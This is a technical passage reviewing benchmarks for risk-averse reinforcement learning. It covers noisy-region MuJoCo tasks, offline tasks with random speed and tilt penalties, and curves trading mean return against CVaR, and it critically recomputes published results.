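In 2024, Luo and colleagues tested their mixture policy, which combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, at a CVaR level of α = 0.2. They again used ten seeds. In HalfCheetah and Ant, they rewarded distance from the starting point and reported the robot's final position, because the return doesn't show which way the robot went.

The mixture policy moved away from the noise in both tasks. Standard CVaR policy gradient learned to avoid the noise in the pendulum task, but its HalfCheetah and Ant always finished close to where they started. Two methods that choose actions using a distributional critic, one with Lim and Malik's correction and one without, generally did poorly on all three tasks.

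A HalfCheetah that barely moves, like the robots that stayed near the start, never reaches X = −3, so it has a perfect visiting rate of zero. A low visiting rate is therefore a good result only alongside evidence that the robot does its job, such as a high return or a long distance covered.

Even a high return may not show that a policy avoids the noisy region because it is risk-averse. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, dropped HalfCheetah and Ant because they saw policies earn high returns while wandering near the starting point. This can happen when the task rewards speed in both directions, as in the 2023 design. A robot can run back and forth between −2 and 2 for the whole episode and never come near the noisy region, whether or not it is risk-averse. Luo and Delage say that designing tasks with well-defined and practically relevant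 risk-averse goals is a research problem in its own right.

Luo and Delage kept the pendulum, with noise of σ = 10 beyond X = 0.01, and trained with ten random seeds at α = 0.2. Return capping, which limits the credit for good episodes, earned high returns but did not consistently avoid the noisy region. The same was true of predictive CVaR policy gradient, which reweights rewards by the estimated chance that the episode will end in the tail. Standard CVaR policy gradient avoided the region but learned slowly. Luo and Delage's method, which adds a second objective based on the quantiles in the tail, earned high returns and rarely entered the region.

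### rsEAC on four tasks

Granados and Pacheco used the pendulum to check that rsEAC, their method for the entropic risk measure, responds to its risk parameter β. They trained it with five seeds at β = −1 (risk-averse) and five at β = 1 (risk-seeking). The risk-averse policies avoided the noisy region, the risk-seeking ones preferred it, and both earned high returns. R-AC, an earlier actor-critic method for the same measure, was numerically unstable, earned low returns and showed no clear response to risk.

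The entropic measure predicts this behaviour exactly. If the noise is normally distributed, each noisy step changes the score by βσ²/2, ignoring discounting. With σ = 1, a noisy step is worth 1.5 points at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = −1, while a quiet step is worth 1. This behaviour is the most convincing result of the noisy-region studies because only the sign of β changes, not the algorithm or the task.

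Granados and Pacheco then compared rsEAC with mean-Gini, mean-variance policy iteration and R-AC on Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained ten seeds of each method for a million steps and tested each policy for 20 episodes every 10,000 steps. rsEAC learned policies that visited the noisy region at a low rate and earned returns comparable to those of the other methods. It outperformed R-AC on every task, and overall it performed about as well as mean-variance policy iteration, with better results on Ant.

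They present these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of any gap. The shaded bands show one standard deviation, whereas those in the 2023 paper show the standard error. With ten seeds, a standard error is about a third of a standard deviation, so the 2023 results look more consistent than they would if their bands also showed one standard deviation.

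The comparison may also be unfair to mean-Gini, which needs several complete episodes for each round of updates (ten in the 2023 HalfCheetah and Swimmer experiments), while the other methods can learn from every step. For this reason, Luo and colleagues plotted mean-variance policy iteration separately from the methods that learn from whole episodes. A fixed budget of a million steps favours methods that use each step efficiently. That efficiency is useful in practice, but it is only weak evidence about which risk measure is better.

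A more serious gap is that all three rival methods tested on these robots are risk-averse, so there is no risk-neutral method for comparison. If left and right are equally easy, a risk-neutral robot should end up on the quiet side in about half of the training runs, and the chance of this happening in all ten runs is 1 in 1,024. But the directions may not be equally easy. In 2024, Luo and colleagues left out MuJoCo tasks in which they found differences between moving forward and backward, and Swimmer, which they had used a year earlier, was not among the tasks they kept. A robot could therefore avoid the noise in Swimmer because the quiet direction is easier.

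rsEAC's two critics could have a similar effect. The algorithm trusts the more pessimistic of the two, and they probably disagree more where the rewards are noisy, so some of the avoidance may come from this pessimism and not from the risk measure. Running the same algorithm with β near zero would show how much. The pendulum experiment has a good substitute for this control in its risk-seeking policies, but the experiments on the three robots do not.

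### What avoiding the noise shows

The noise is as likely to raise the robot's reward as to lower it. Over 100 noisy steps at σ = 10, the robot has about a 2.3% chance of losing more than 200 points to the noise and the same chance of gaining more than 200. The noise doesn't change the robot's motion, and good luck at later steps can make up for bad luck at earlier ones. A fall or a collision has none of these properties, so a low rate of visits to the noisy region is weak evidence that a method prevents catastrophes.

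Some of these tasks do not register a fall. In the versions of HalfCheetah and Ant that Luo and colleagues used, an episode ends only after 500 steps, even if the robot lands on its back. The pendulum task does have a real failure, since the episode ends when the pole tips too far, but the noise does not affect how the pole moves.

The bell curve also hides the differences between risk measures. The delivery robot that crashed once in 1,000 trips divided the measures because its losses lay far out on one side. A bell curve has no such lopsided tail, and the average and the standard deviation describe it completely. For 100 noisy steps at σ = 10, the effects are as follows:

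- The Gini deviation is about 56 points.
- CVaR at α = 0.2 is 140 points below the average.
- The Wang distortion at η = 0.75 is 75 points below the average.
- The entropic measure at β = −0.01 is 50 points below the average.

These figures differ in size, but they all grow with σ, so the quiet side scores better on all four measures. The mean-variance approximation of the entropic measure, which was far off for the delivery robot, is exact for bell-curve noise. The test therefore can't show whether a policy chosen using one of these measures would risk a rare crash.

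In a 2025 comparison of nine measures of variability, Luo and colleagues showed that the shape of the noise matters. They used a small maze with one noisy cell and tried four kinds of noise, including a heavy-tailed one and a custom one with outliers. Variance and semi-variance made training unstable, while agents trained with the other seven measures learned the cautious path. But the custom noise revealed a weakness in the inter-quantile range that normally distributed noise would not have. Agents using this measure learned more slowly because it excludes values below the 5% quantile and above the 95% quantile, where the outliers lay.

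*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses the pendulum task with σ = 10 but clips the noise to between −20 and 20. Clipping affects fewer than 5% of the draws, but these include the rarest and largest losses, which are the closest thing in this task to a catastrophe. With the clipped noise, the paper's two methods kept the cart out of the noisy region more than the comparison method did.

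### Caution at no cost

In most of these tasks, a robot can avoid the noise without losing reward. HalfCheetah can run right instead of left for the same reward, and the pendulum can balance just to the left of the boundary. When average returns are equal, any positive penalty on variance makes the quiet side better. Such tasks therefore can't show how much return an algorithm would sacrifice for safety, or whether it would sacrifice too much. Both matter for a real robot because its safe route is usually slower.

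The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. In 2023, Luo and colleagues left out other MuJoCo tasks because risk-neutral training failed on them once they added similar noise. This was sensible, because if a risk-averse method had failed there too, they could not have told whether its design or the noise had caused the failure. But the published results come only from tasks where an agent can learn well despite the noise, so they may be better than a designer should expect on a new robot.

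### Why the test is still useful

Because the averages are equal, the test is a poor guide to trade-offs but a good way to check whether an algorithm is risk-averse at all. An agent that maximizes only the average gains nothing by avoiding the noisy region. If an agent trained with a risk measure avoids the region and still performs well, while a risk-neutral version of the same algorithm doesn't avoid it, the risk measure is probably the cause.

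Several algorithms fail this test, even though the noise is at a fixed, visible location and they can sample it thousands of times. R-AC failed on the pendulum, standard CVaR policy gradient failed on HalfCheetah and Ant, and return capping did not reliably avoid the noise around the pendulum. An algorithm that fails with this much data is unlikely to learn from a crash that happens once in 1,000 episodes.

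The test also needs few episodes. Twenty episodes of 500 steps give 10,000 steps for estimating how often the agent visits the noisy region, but they would rarely include a crash that happens once in 1,000 episodes. Noisy-region tasks are therefore a good way to find broken algorithms before running safety tests that need many more episodes.

### A version with rare, one-sided harm

A few changes would make the test resemble catastrophic failure much more closely. The numbers below are for an invented version of HalfCheetah in which an ordinary step earns 1 point and an episode lasts 500 steps.

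1. **Make the dangerous side pay more.** Each step in the region earns 1.05 points, so a robot that spends 400 steps there gains 20 points over a robot that stays out.
2. **Make the harm one-sided and final.** Replace the noise with a small chance that a motor fails, the robot falls and the episode ends. Set the penalty so that a failure costs about 1,100 points in total, including the reward for the steps that the robot never takes.
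3. **Make it rare.** A chance of 2.5 in a million per step gives about one failure per 1,000 episodes. The average return is then 518.9 inside the region and 500 outside, so a risk-neutral robot goes in. CVaR favours staying out only when α is below 0.001 × 1,100/20 = 0.055.
4. **Add controls.** Train a risk-neutral version of each algorithm, and repeat the test with the region on the other side of the track.
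5. **Count failures.** Report the number of falls, the return of the episodes without a fall and the visiting rate.

Measured by spread, this region is much less risky than one with the usual noise. The motor failure adds a standard deviation of about 35 points to the return, whereas 400 steps of the usual noise at σ = 10 add 200. A useful extra control would be a region with the same average return and Gaussian noise of σ ≈ 1.7 per step, to match the motor failure's variance. A method that penalises variance should treat the two regions alike, while a method that gives extra weight to catastrophes should more strongly avoid the one where the robot can fall.

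Training would be harder too. A million steps make up 2,000 episodes, so a robot that always entered the region would experience only about two failures. Researchers could start with one failure per ten episodes and make failures rarer until the algorithm no longer learns to avoid the region. This would show the lowest failure rate at which each algorithm can learn to avoid the region with a given amount of training.

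*RAMAC* (2025), a study of offline training, already includes some of these features. In its MuJoCo tasks, a robot that moves too fast or tilts too far risks a random penalty and an early end to the episode.

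## Testing in simulated tasks with random penalties

In a second family of risky tasks, the risk comes from dangerous behaviour. Whenever the robot goes too fast or leans too far, it may receive a large penalty, and no random bonus offsets it. Such penalties resemble accidents much more than zero-mean noise does. Researchers mostly use these tasks to test offline training, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded data.

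### Penalties for speeding and leaning

Armengol Urpí and colleagues designed the standard versions in 2021. They altered three MuJoCo tasks: HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot called Walker2D and a one-legged robot called Hopper. For HalfCheetah, the reward at each step is

original reward − 70 × [speed above the limit] × B

The bracket is 1 when the robot exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. B is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Walker2D and Hopper lose points in the same way when their bodies tilt too far.

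| Robot | Risky behaviour | Penalty (probability 0.1) | Average loss per risky step | Longest episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Speed above 4 or 10, depending on the data | 70 | 7 | 200 steps |
| Walker2D | Tilt beyond 0.5 radians (29 degrees) | 30 | 3 | 500 steps |
| Hopper | Tilt beyond 0.1 radians (6 degrees) | 50 | 5 | 500 steps |

The episode ends if Walker2D or Hopper tilts to twice its limit, which counts as a fall. The penalties have no physical effect, so a HalfCheetah keeps running at full speed after a penalty that represents it breaking.

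The recorded data come from D4RL, a public collection for offline training. "Expert" data come from a fully trained policy and "medium" data from one about half as good. Armengol Urpí and colleagues changed only the rewards in these data. The speed limit for HalfCheetah is 4 with medium data and 10 with expert data.

### Why a critic misjudges actions it has never seen

Offline training suits physical systems because a robot that learns from recordings can't break anything while it learns. But if an offline agent overrates an action, it can't correct its estimate in the usual way, by trying the action and getting a poor result.

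The critic's training target for each recorded step includes the value of the current policy's next action. If the recordings contain nothing like that action, its value is a guess, and training passes the error back to earlier states. The policy makes this worse because it is trained to choose the action with the highest predicted value. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 100 points, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 131, so the policy will usually pick an action because the critic overestimates its value.

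### How O-RAAC works

Armengol Urpí and colleagues' method, O-RAAC, keeps the policy close to the recorded actions and lets it be cautious within that range:

1. An imitation model learns which actions the recorded policy took in each state. In a new state, it proposes a similar action, b.
2. The actor adds a limited correction: action = b + λ × correction. In most of the tasks, λ is 0.25.
3. A distributional critic learns the quantiles of the return. Because the corrected actions stay near recorded ones, its targets involve less guessing.
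4. To estimate CVaR at α = 0.1, the algorithm averages the critic's predictions at eight random quantile levels between 0 and 0.1. It then adjusts the correction to raise this average.

With λ near zero, the policy copies the recordings, including their risky actions, while with λ near one it chooses actions that the critic can't evaluate. The method needs both the imitation model and the risk-averse actor and critic. On HalfCheetah with medium data, the full method had a CVaR of 214, compared with 10 for the imitation model alone and −55 for the actor and critic alone.

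The table compares O-RAAC with two risk-neutral methods. O-D4PG is the same algorithm as O-RAAC but optimizes the average return, and BEAR is a separate offline method. Each cell gives the CVaR at 0.1, the mean return and the average number of steps per episode.

| Task and data | O-RAAC | O-D4PG | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 214 / 331 / 200 | 66 / 341 / 200 | 15 / 312 / 200 |
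| HalfCheetah, expert | 595 / 1,180 / 200 | 556 / 1,010 / 200 | 44 / 557 / 200 |
| Walker2D, medium | 751 / 1,282 / 397 | 31 / 308 / 249 | 517 / 1,318 / 468 |
| Hopper, expert | 980 / 1,385 / 494 | 606 / 783 / 268 | 852 / 1,180 / 431 |

O-RAAC has the best CVaR in all four rows. The step counts come closer to measuring catastrophe, because an episode of Walker2D or Hopper ends early only if the robot falls. O-RAAC outlasted both rivals on Hopper, but BEAR outlasted it on Walker2D with medium data and with expert data (463 steps against 432), although Armengol Urpí and colleagues write that O-RAAC also lasts longer in these tasks.

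O-RAAC averaged 397 steps out of 500 on Walker2D, so at least a fifth of its episodes ended in a fall. A less risk-averse version, trained at α = 0.25, averaged 479 steps, although its CVaR was only 497. The policy with the best CVaR was therefore not the one that stayed up longest. In this task, a policy that falls loses only the reward from the remaining steps, about 3 points each, and it can make up for that by earning more while it is upright.

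### Twenty breakdowns in ten seconds

Armengol Urpí and colleagues say the HalfCheetah penalty models the robot breaking, which they call "rare but catastrophic". *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers rewards from a risk-averse expert's demonstrations, also uses that phrase for the same penalty.

The penalty is common. A HalfCheetah that stays above the limit for all 200 steps, about ten seconds of simulated time, receives 20 penalties on average. The chance that it receives none is less than one in a billion. In the worst tenth of such episodes, it receives about 28, so a method that optimises CVaR is comparing episodes with 28 penalties to episodes with 20. *RAMAC* halves the probability of a penalty at each step above the limit to 0.05, which still gives an average of ten per episode. The recorded data also contain many penalties, about 50,000 if 500,000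 of a million steps exceed the limit.

A good risk-neutral policy should also slow down to avoid the penalties. HalfCheetah's original reward is its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small deduction for motor effort. Above the speed limit, the robot loses an average of 7 points per step, so speeding increases the average reward only if the robot exceeds the limit by more than 7 m/s. It would have to run faster than 11 m/s with the medium data and 17 m/s with the expert data, well beyond the typical speeds in the recordings.

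Such a policy would also earn far more than the published ones did. HalfCheetah's speed varies within each stride, so its average speed must be somewhat below the limit. A robot that averaged 3 m/s and always stayed below 4 m/s would earn 600 points in 200 steps, or about 500 after subtracting the penalty for motor effort. O-D4PG earned 341 with the medium data, well short of its own objective, and O-RAAC's mean was no better.

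The same reasoning applies to the other two robots. To offset the average penalty, Walker2D would have to gain 3 m/s by leaning, and Hopper would have to gain 5 m/s. On the medium data, O-RAAC's Hopper earned only about 3 points per step in total.

HalfCheetah would be a real test of risk aversion if the penalty had a probability of 1% instead of 10%. A robot running at 5 m/s instead of 4 would then gain about 60 points per episode on average, but its CVaR at 0.1 would fall by about 130. A risk-neutral agent should therefore choose the faster speed, and an agent that optimises CVaR should choose the slower one.

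### What the gaps between methods measure

When the safe behaviour also has the better average, a higher CVaR may only mean that a method has learned the task better. The mean returns help to show whether better learning or risk aversion explains the difference. On Walker2D with medium data, O-RAAC's mean was four times O-D4PG's. O-D4PG is risk-neutral, so if it had succeeded in maximising the mean, its mean could not have been lower than O-RAAC's. Much of the gap in CVaR must therefore come from O-D4PG's failure to learn. On HalfCheetah with expert data, O-D4PG learned to slow down, and its CVaR was only 39 points below O-RAAC's, although results varied by around 200 points between training runs.

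Risk aversion may still have helped O-RAAC to learn. Armengol Urpí and colleagues argue that the pessimism built into CVaR protects against gaps in the data. In their example, Hopper with expert data, O-D4PG moved away from the risky tilt in the recordings but overshot to the opposite side, where the critic had little data. If this explanation is right, risk aversion improved these policies by guarding against the critic's lack of data, and the random penalties had little to do with the improvement.

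*Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) provides a better-controlled comparison. Its method, CODAC, trains a distributional critic without imitating the recorded policy. An extra term in the critic's training pushes down every predicted quantile for actions the policy being trained might choose, and pushes the quantiles for recorded actions back up. The paper proves that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions, giving this term enough weight keeps every predicted quantile at or below its true value with high probability.

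On the original Walker2D task, CODAC's critic predicted returns far more accurately than O-RAAC's when both were trained on "mixed" data, which contain everything the medium agent did while it was learning. O-RAAC's critic predicted an average return of 770,000, but the actual figure was 118. CODAC's critic predicted 98, and the actual figure was 127.

Ma and colleagues trained CODAC once to maximise CVaR and once to maximise the mean, which isolates the effect of the objective. The risk-averse version had the better CVaR in only five of nine combinations of robot and dataset, all with random penalties. On Walker2D with medium data it did worse on both measures, with a CVaR of 902 against 1,159 and a mean of 1,121 against 1,537. They suggest that noisy estimates of CVaR can make training unstable, and that mean and CVaR are highly correlated in these tasks, which is what the HalfCheetah calculation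 predicts.

They also counted violations. With the mixed data, the risk-averse HalfCheetah spent 11% of its steps above the speed limit, against 54% for the risk-neutral one. On Walker2D the order was reversed, with 15% of steps beyond the tilt limit for the risk-averse version and 9% for the risk-neutral one. Each figure comes from one trained agent and ten episodes. (The HalfCheetah figures also have a problem. A robot that spends 54% of its time above 4 m/s and never runs backwards must average at least 2.16 m/s, but the same table gives 2.02.)

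Later improvements are also hard to credit to the risk objective alone. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) presents methods that generally outperform O-RAAC and CODAC on these tasks, but attributes part of the improvement to the stronger offline algorithms they build on.

### Tasks where caution has a price

Ma and colleagues also built two navigation tasks in which a hazardous circle lies between many of the starting points and the goal. In Risky PointMass, a dot moves around a square with sides of length 1. At each step it loses points equal to its distance from the goal plus 0.1, and inside the circle it also has a 10% chance per step of losing another 50. At the circle's centre, the dot loses about 0.67 points per step before any penalty, and the penalty averages 5 points per step, so going round is clearly better on average.

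Risk-averse CODAC never entered the circle, and its mean return was −6.1, compared with −8.6 for the risk-neutral version. The risk-neutral version had the better median (−4.1 against −4.9) because most of its trips through the circle incurred no penalty.

Risky Ant is a more demanding test because the distances are larger. The four-legged robot loses about 7 points for each step near the centre of the circle, while the random penalty averages about 5. The paper gives two versions of this penalty, 50 points with probability 0.1 and 90 with probability 0.05. If the robot starts directly behind the circle and moves at a steady speed, it loses roughly as many points on average by crossing the circle as by going round it. From there, a risk-neutral agent has little reason to take the detour, but an agent that optimises CVaR has a strong reason to do so.

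Risk-averse CODAC spent an average of 3.5 steps per episode inside the circle, compared with 9.4 for risk-neutral CODAC and 12 for O-RAAC. The risk-averse version had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral one (−687 against −847) and a slightly worse mean (−456 against −433), but the difference in means is no larger than the variation between training runs. This is the most convincing result for risk aversion in the tasks with random penalties, because the two versions of CODAC differ only in their objective and an agent that maximizes the average return has little reason to avoid the danger.

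The clearest trade-off between mean score and CVaR comes from a task that involves no robot. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) trained an agent to exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline. The exchange rate starts near 1 and tends to drift up towards 1.5, so waiting raises the average return, but the rate may fall just before the deadline. Their method, 1R2R, had a mean score of 79 and a CVaR of 64. Without its risk-averse step, it had a mean of 100 and a CVaR of 31. CODAC was more cautious than 1R2R, with a mean of 74 and the highest CVaR, 68. O-RAAC scored zero on both measures.

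### Replacing penalties with pushes

For robots, Rigter and colleagues replaced the random penalties with random forces, which affect the robot's body and not just its reward. A force that changes gradually, like wind, pushes Hopper or Walker2D forwards or backwards and can knock it over, which ends the episode. They left out HalfCheetah because its episodes don't end when it falls.

1R2R learns a simulator from the recordings and trains the policy partly inside it:

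1. Five neural networks learn to predict the next state and reward.
2. For each simulated step, the algorithm draws ten possible next states from these networks.
3. It ranks them by predicted value and picks at random among the worst. At a CVaR level of 0.7, it picks from the worst seven.
4. An ordinary actor-critic learns from an equal mix of these simulated steps and real recorded ones.

The networks' predictions differ most where there is little recorded data, so the ten candidates are more spread out there and the worst ones look particularly bad. The same rule therefore steers the policy away from both chance events and situations that the data don't cover. A level of 0.7 is more cautious than it sounds because the algorithm applies it at every step.

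The researchers tested two robots with two strengths of force and three kinds of recording, for a total of twelve data sets. O-RAAC had a lower CVaR than 1R2R on all twelve, while CODAC did better than 1R2R on three. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the mean return of an expert trained online, the CVaR scores average 37 for 1R2R, 34 for CODAC and 10 for O-RAAC. The researchers report that 1R2R considerably outperformed both methods, which is true of O-RAAC, but CODAC was much closer.

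Two risk-neutral methods averaged higher than all three. CQL, which lowers the predicted value of unrecorded actions, averaged 42, and TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, averaged 41. Rigter and colleagues tuned both for CVaR, but neither has a risk measure in its training objective. Their advantage comes entirely from the data sets that mix medium and expert recordings, which 1R2R handled badly. On the other eight data sets, 1R2R averaged 37, CQL 34 and TD3+BC 33.

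Removing the risk-averse step from 1R2R usually lowered its CVaR or made training diverge, but it often lowered the mean as well. With strong forces on Hopper and recordings of a medium agent's training, 1R2R had a CVaR of 51 and a mean of 114, compared with 31 and 48 without risk aversion. This repeats the pattern from O-RAAC and O-D4PG and suggests that much of the benefit comes from protection against errors in the learned simulator. The results are returns, so they don't show how often the pushes knocked each robot over.

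### Changing the level of caution after training

*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) reports the most recent results on the penalty tasks. The method plans the robot's next 32 states with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The model gradually refines random noise into a plausible plan. At each refinement, a distributional critic estimates the plan's CVaR and nudges the plan towards a better one. Another network then infers the action that leads to the first planned state. The critic learns directly from the recorded returns, so it doesn't need to estimate the value of unrecorded actions.

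On HalfCheetah with medium data, RS-Diffuser had a CVaR of 292 and a mean of 431, compared with 214 and 331 for O-RAAC. In Risky Ant, it spent 2.7 steps per episode inside the circle, compared with 3.5 for CODAC, and had a higher mean. Two problems make the comparison less reliable. The O-RAAC figures for HalfCheetah are identical to those published in 2021 for episodes of 200 steps, while Gong gives a maximum of 500 steps. For Hopper and Walker2D with mixed data, the printed CVaR is higher than the mean, which is impossible, so the two columns are probably swapped.

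A second experiment says more about risk aversion, because the same trained model can plan at different levels of caution:

| Level of CVaR used in planning | HalfCheetah, medium: CVaR at 0.1 / mean | HalfCheetah, expert: CVaR at 0.1 / mean |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 305 / 408 | 826 / 1,361 |
| α = 0.1 | 292 / 431 | 793 / 1,409 |
| α = 0.2 | 271 / 452 | 742 / 1,463 |

More caution improves the tail and worsens the mean in both columns and in the mixed data. This fits the earlier calculation. Running steadily above the limit is never worthwhile, but a robot that runs close to it will sometimes cross it for a step or two. A wider margin prevents some of those penalties but slows the robot. The effect is modest, and with the expert data the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Gong doesn't report a risk-neutral setting for this experiment, although it would have required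 no retraining and would have shown how much of the method's lead depends on risk aversion.

### Offline training with online tests

All these methods learn from recorded data, but the researchers used the simulator to choose which policies and settings to report. Armengol Urpí et al. kept the policy with the best CVaR in test runs. Ma et al. and Rigter et al. chose their settings by running trained policies and comparing the results. On a physical robot, any of these runs could cause the kind of accident that offline training is meant to avoid.

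The penalty tasks also have the same hazard in the recordings as in the test. *RAMAC* states this as part of its design, and O-RAAC and CODAC worked the same way. A robot that learns to stay below 4 m/s has trained on thousands of penalties for exceeding that speed. Recordings from a real robot would contain few breakdowns to learn from, and perhaps none.

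## Weighing fewer failures against average performance

An engineer has to test a range of risk levels and plot the results to see how much caution lowers average performance and whether a milder setting would have prevented nearly as many failures. Comparing one cautious policy with one risk-neutral policy shows only whether caution helped.

### Drawing a trade-off curve

1. Train the same algorithm at several risk levels, including a risk-neutral one, with several random seeds each.
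2. Run every policy on the same test episodes. Record the mean return, the CVaR, the failure rate and the share of episodes in which the robot completes its task.
3. Plot mean return against CVaR, and mean return against failure rate.
4. On each plot, discard any setting that another setting beats on both axes. The remaining settings form the trade-off curve.
5. Read off how much mean return each further improvement costs.

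Both plots are necessary because a reward function can give failures too little weight. On Walker2D with medium data, for example, the O-RAAC policy with the best CVaR fell sooner than a less cautious version.

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, published enough data for the second plot. At the South Korean company NAVER LABS, they trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive through a series of waypoints. An episode lasts 1,000 steps (about 140 seconds), and a collision costs 10 points. They tested 24 combinations of algorithm and setting for 500 episodes each. When the robot could measure distance in only 18 directions, five combinations survive step 4:

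| Algorithm and risk setting | Collisions per episode | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| DSAC, power law at −2 | 0.54 | 525.5 |
| RC-DSAC, CVaR at 0.5 | 0.29 | 512.0 |
| RC-DSAC, power law at −0.5 | 0.23 | 488.3 |
| RC-DSAC, CVaR at 0.25 | 0.19 | 487.8 |
| RC-DSAC, power law at −1.5 | 0.17 | 479.0 |

DSAC and RC-DSAC both use a distributional critic, but DSAC trains a separate policy for each risk level, while RC-DSAC trains one policy that takes the level as an input. The power-law measure is only mildly risk-averse. At −1 it equals the average result of the worse of two episodes, and at −2 the average result of the worst of three, so a rare crash never counts more than three times as much as it would in a plain average.

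Reducing collisions from 0.54 to 0.29 lowers return by 13.5 points, or 54 points per collision avoided. Reducing them further to 0.19 lowers return by about 240 points per collision avoided. A designer willing to give up at most 100 points to prevent a collision should therefore stop at 0.29. The last three rows are too close to rank, because the collision rates have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03 and each algorithm was trained only once per risk measure or level.

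Even the safest of these policies collides about once every 14 minutes. In *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021), a NAVER LABS blog post about this work, the researchers call the collision rates disappointing and partly blame the sparse, low-cost sensors.

The full results also show how little of the improvement requires risk aversion. SAC, a risk-neutral method with an ordinary critic, had 1.62 collisions per episode. RC-DSAC had 0.55 at its risk-neutral setting and 0.19 with CVaR at 0.25, so three quarters of the reduction came before any caution. (The risk-neutral setting may have benefited from sharing a network with the cautious ones.)

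Choi and colleagues also tried a risk-neutral method with the collision penalty doubled to 20 points, which resulted in 0.81 collisions per episode. They suggest that risk-aware methods can work better than a higher penalty. But the curve implies a trade-off of 54 to 240 points per collision, so a penalty of 20 was too low for a fair comparison.

### What caution costs the one-dimensional car

Armengol Urpí and colleagues built a driving task small enough to check by hand. A car starts at rest and has to travel 2.5 units along a line, choosing an acceleration between −1 and 1 every 0.1 time units. It loses 10 points at each step and gains 370 on arrival. At speeds above 1, each step also has a 20% chance of a 25-point penalty, which represents a crash or a speeding fine.

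| Policy | Mean return | CVaR at 0.1 | Speeding steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, risk-neutral | 79.8 | 15.6 | 13 | 24 |
| RAAC, risk-averse | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |

RAAC is O-RAAC without the imitation model, and here it learns by driving rather than from recordings. It stays below the speed limit, so no penalty can occur and its mean equals its CVaR. The risk-neutral car accelerates all the way. Its chance of avoiding a penalty for 13 steps is 0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5%, so about 94% of its runs include at least one. A policy that maximises the mean can take these penalties fully into account and still speed, because arriving early adds more reward than the penalties remove on average. Armengol Urpí and colleagues instead write that the risk-neutral car ignores the low-probability penalties.

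How large would the penalty P have to be for the two policies to tie on average? With the stated rewards and the step counts in the table, the mean returns are

fast car: 370 − 24 × 10 − 13 × 0.2 × P = 130 − 2.6P

slow car: 370 − 33 × 10 = 40

The two policies have the same average return when the penalty is about 35 points. If the designers had set the penalty at 40 points instead of 25, a risk-neutral agent would also have preferred the slow policy.

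At P = 25, these formulas give means of 65 and 40, which are lower than the published ones. The published step counts probably include the starting position, since full acceleration covers the distance in 23 steps. Removing one step from each count, and also one speeding step for the fast car, gives means of 80 and 50 and a CVaR of 16 for the fast car. These figures are close to the published ones. With these corrections, the two cars tie at a higher value of P, 37.5.

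The same physics shows that RAAC gives up more return than caution requires. A car that accelerates fully up to the speed limit and then holds that speed arrives in 30 steps with a return of 70 points. Perfect caution would therefore lower mean return by about 10 points. The other 22 points of the gap come from imperfect learning.

A third method, WCPG, also optimises CVaR but learned the fast policy. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that returns follow a bell curve. That can't be the whole explanation, because a bell curve with the correct mean and variance would put the fast car's CVaR at about 19, far below 48. WCPG must also have either underestimated the variance, as they suggest, or never found the slow policy.

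### Why the mean can fall, stay level or rise

Caution lowers mean return when the risky behaviour increases reward, as speeding does for the car. The same happens in the currency-exchange task of Rigter and colleagues, whose results give a full curve of mean return against CVaR. Six of the 13 methods and variants they tested lie on this curve, which runs from TD3+BC, with a mean of 100 and a CVaR of 27, to CODAC at the cautious end. Adding the Wang measure to 1R2R lowers mean return by about 0.6 points for each point of CVaR gained. Going from there to CODAC lowers it by about 1.6 points for each point gained, the steepest loss on the curve.

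In the noisy-region tasks used by Granados and Pacheco, more caution can leave average performance unchanged. The trade-off curve is then a single point, so there is no reason to choose a less cautious setting. A designer who sees a result like this on a real robot should check whether the reward accounts for the time and battery charge that a detour uses.

Caution can also raise the mean return, partly because a failure cuts off later rewards. On Hopper with medium data, O-RAAC's mean return was about a third higher than that of its risk-neutral counterpart. Both earned about 3 points per step, but O-RAAC stayed up for 499 steps instead of 359.

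The other reason is that risk-averse training can protect against errors in what the agent has learned. Rigter and colleagues tested this on simulated HIV treatment, where the agent chooses doses of two drugs whose effectiveness varies at random. 1R2R had a mean of 74 and a CVaR of 54, compared with 57 and 41 without its risk-averse step. However, RAMBO scored 73 and 53 without any risk measure, so training on a deliberately pessimistic model of the environment was apparently enough to get similar results.

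Within one task, adding caution can first raise the average return and then lower it. In the navigation test with 18 distance readings, lowering RC-DSAC's CVaR level from 1 to 0.5 made it more cautious, which cut collisions from 0.55 to 0.29 per episode and slightly raised the return, from 505 to 512. The return rose because the robot earns nothing for progress while it touches an obstacle. Lowering the level again, to 0.25, prevented fewer additional collisions than the first reduction did and cut the return to 488.

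### When caution stops the robot

If the objective is risk-averse enough, the best policy is to stay parked, because a parked car never crashes. In the driving example of Knox and colleagues, with the crash loss set at 1,000, parking scores better than driving at the tolerated crash rate for any CVaR level below 0.02. Training has worked correctly in this case, so only a different risk level or reward will make the car drive.

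Numerical errors can produce the same behaviour. In Granados and Pacheco's cliff world, an agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid. It loses 1 point for each move and 10 for falling off the cliff, which ends the episode. Each move has a 20% chance of taking it to a random neighbouring cell. At milder negative values of β, the agent generally took a longer path away from the cliff. At β = −10 it never reached its destination, which Granados and Pacheco blame on numerical errors.

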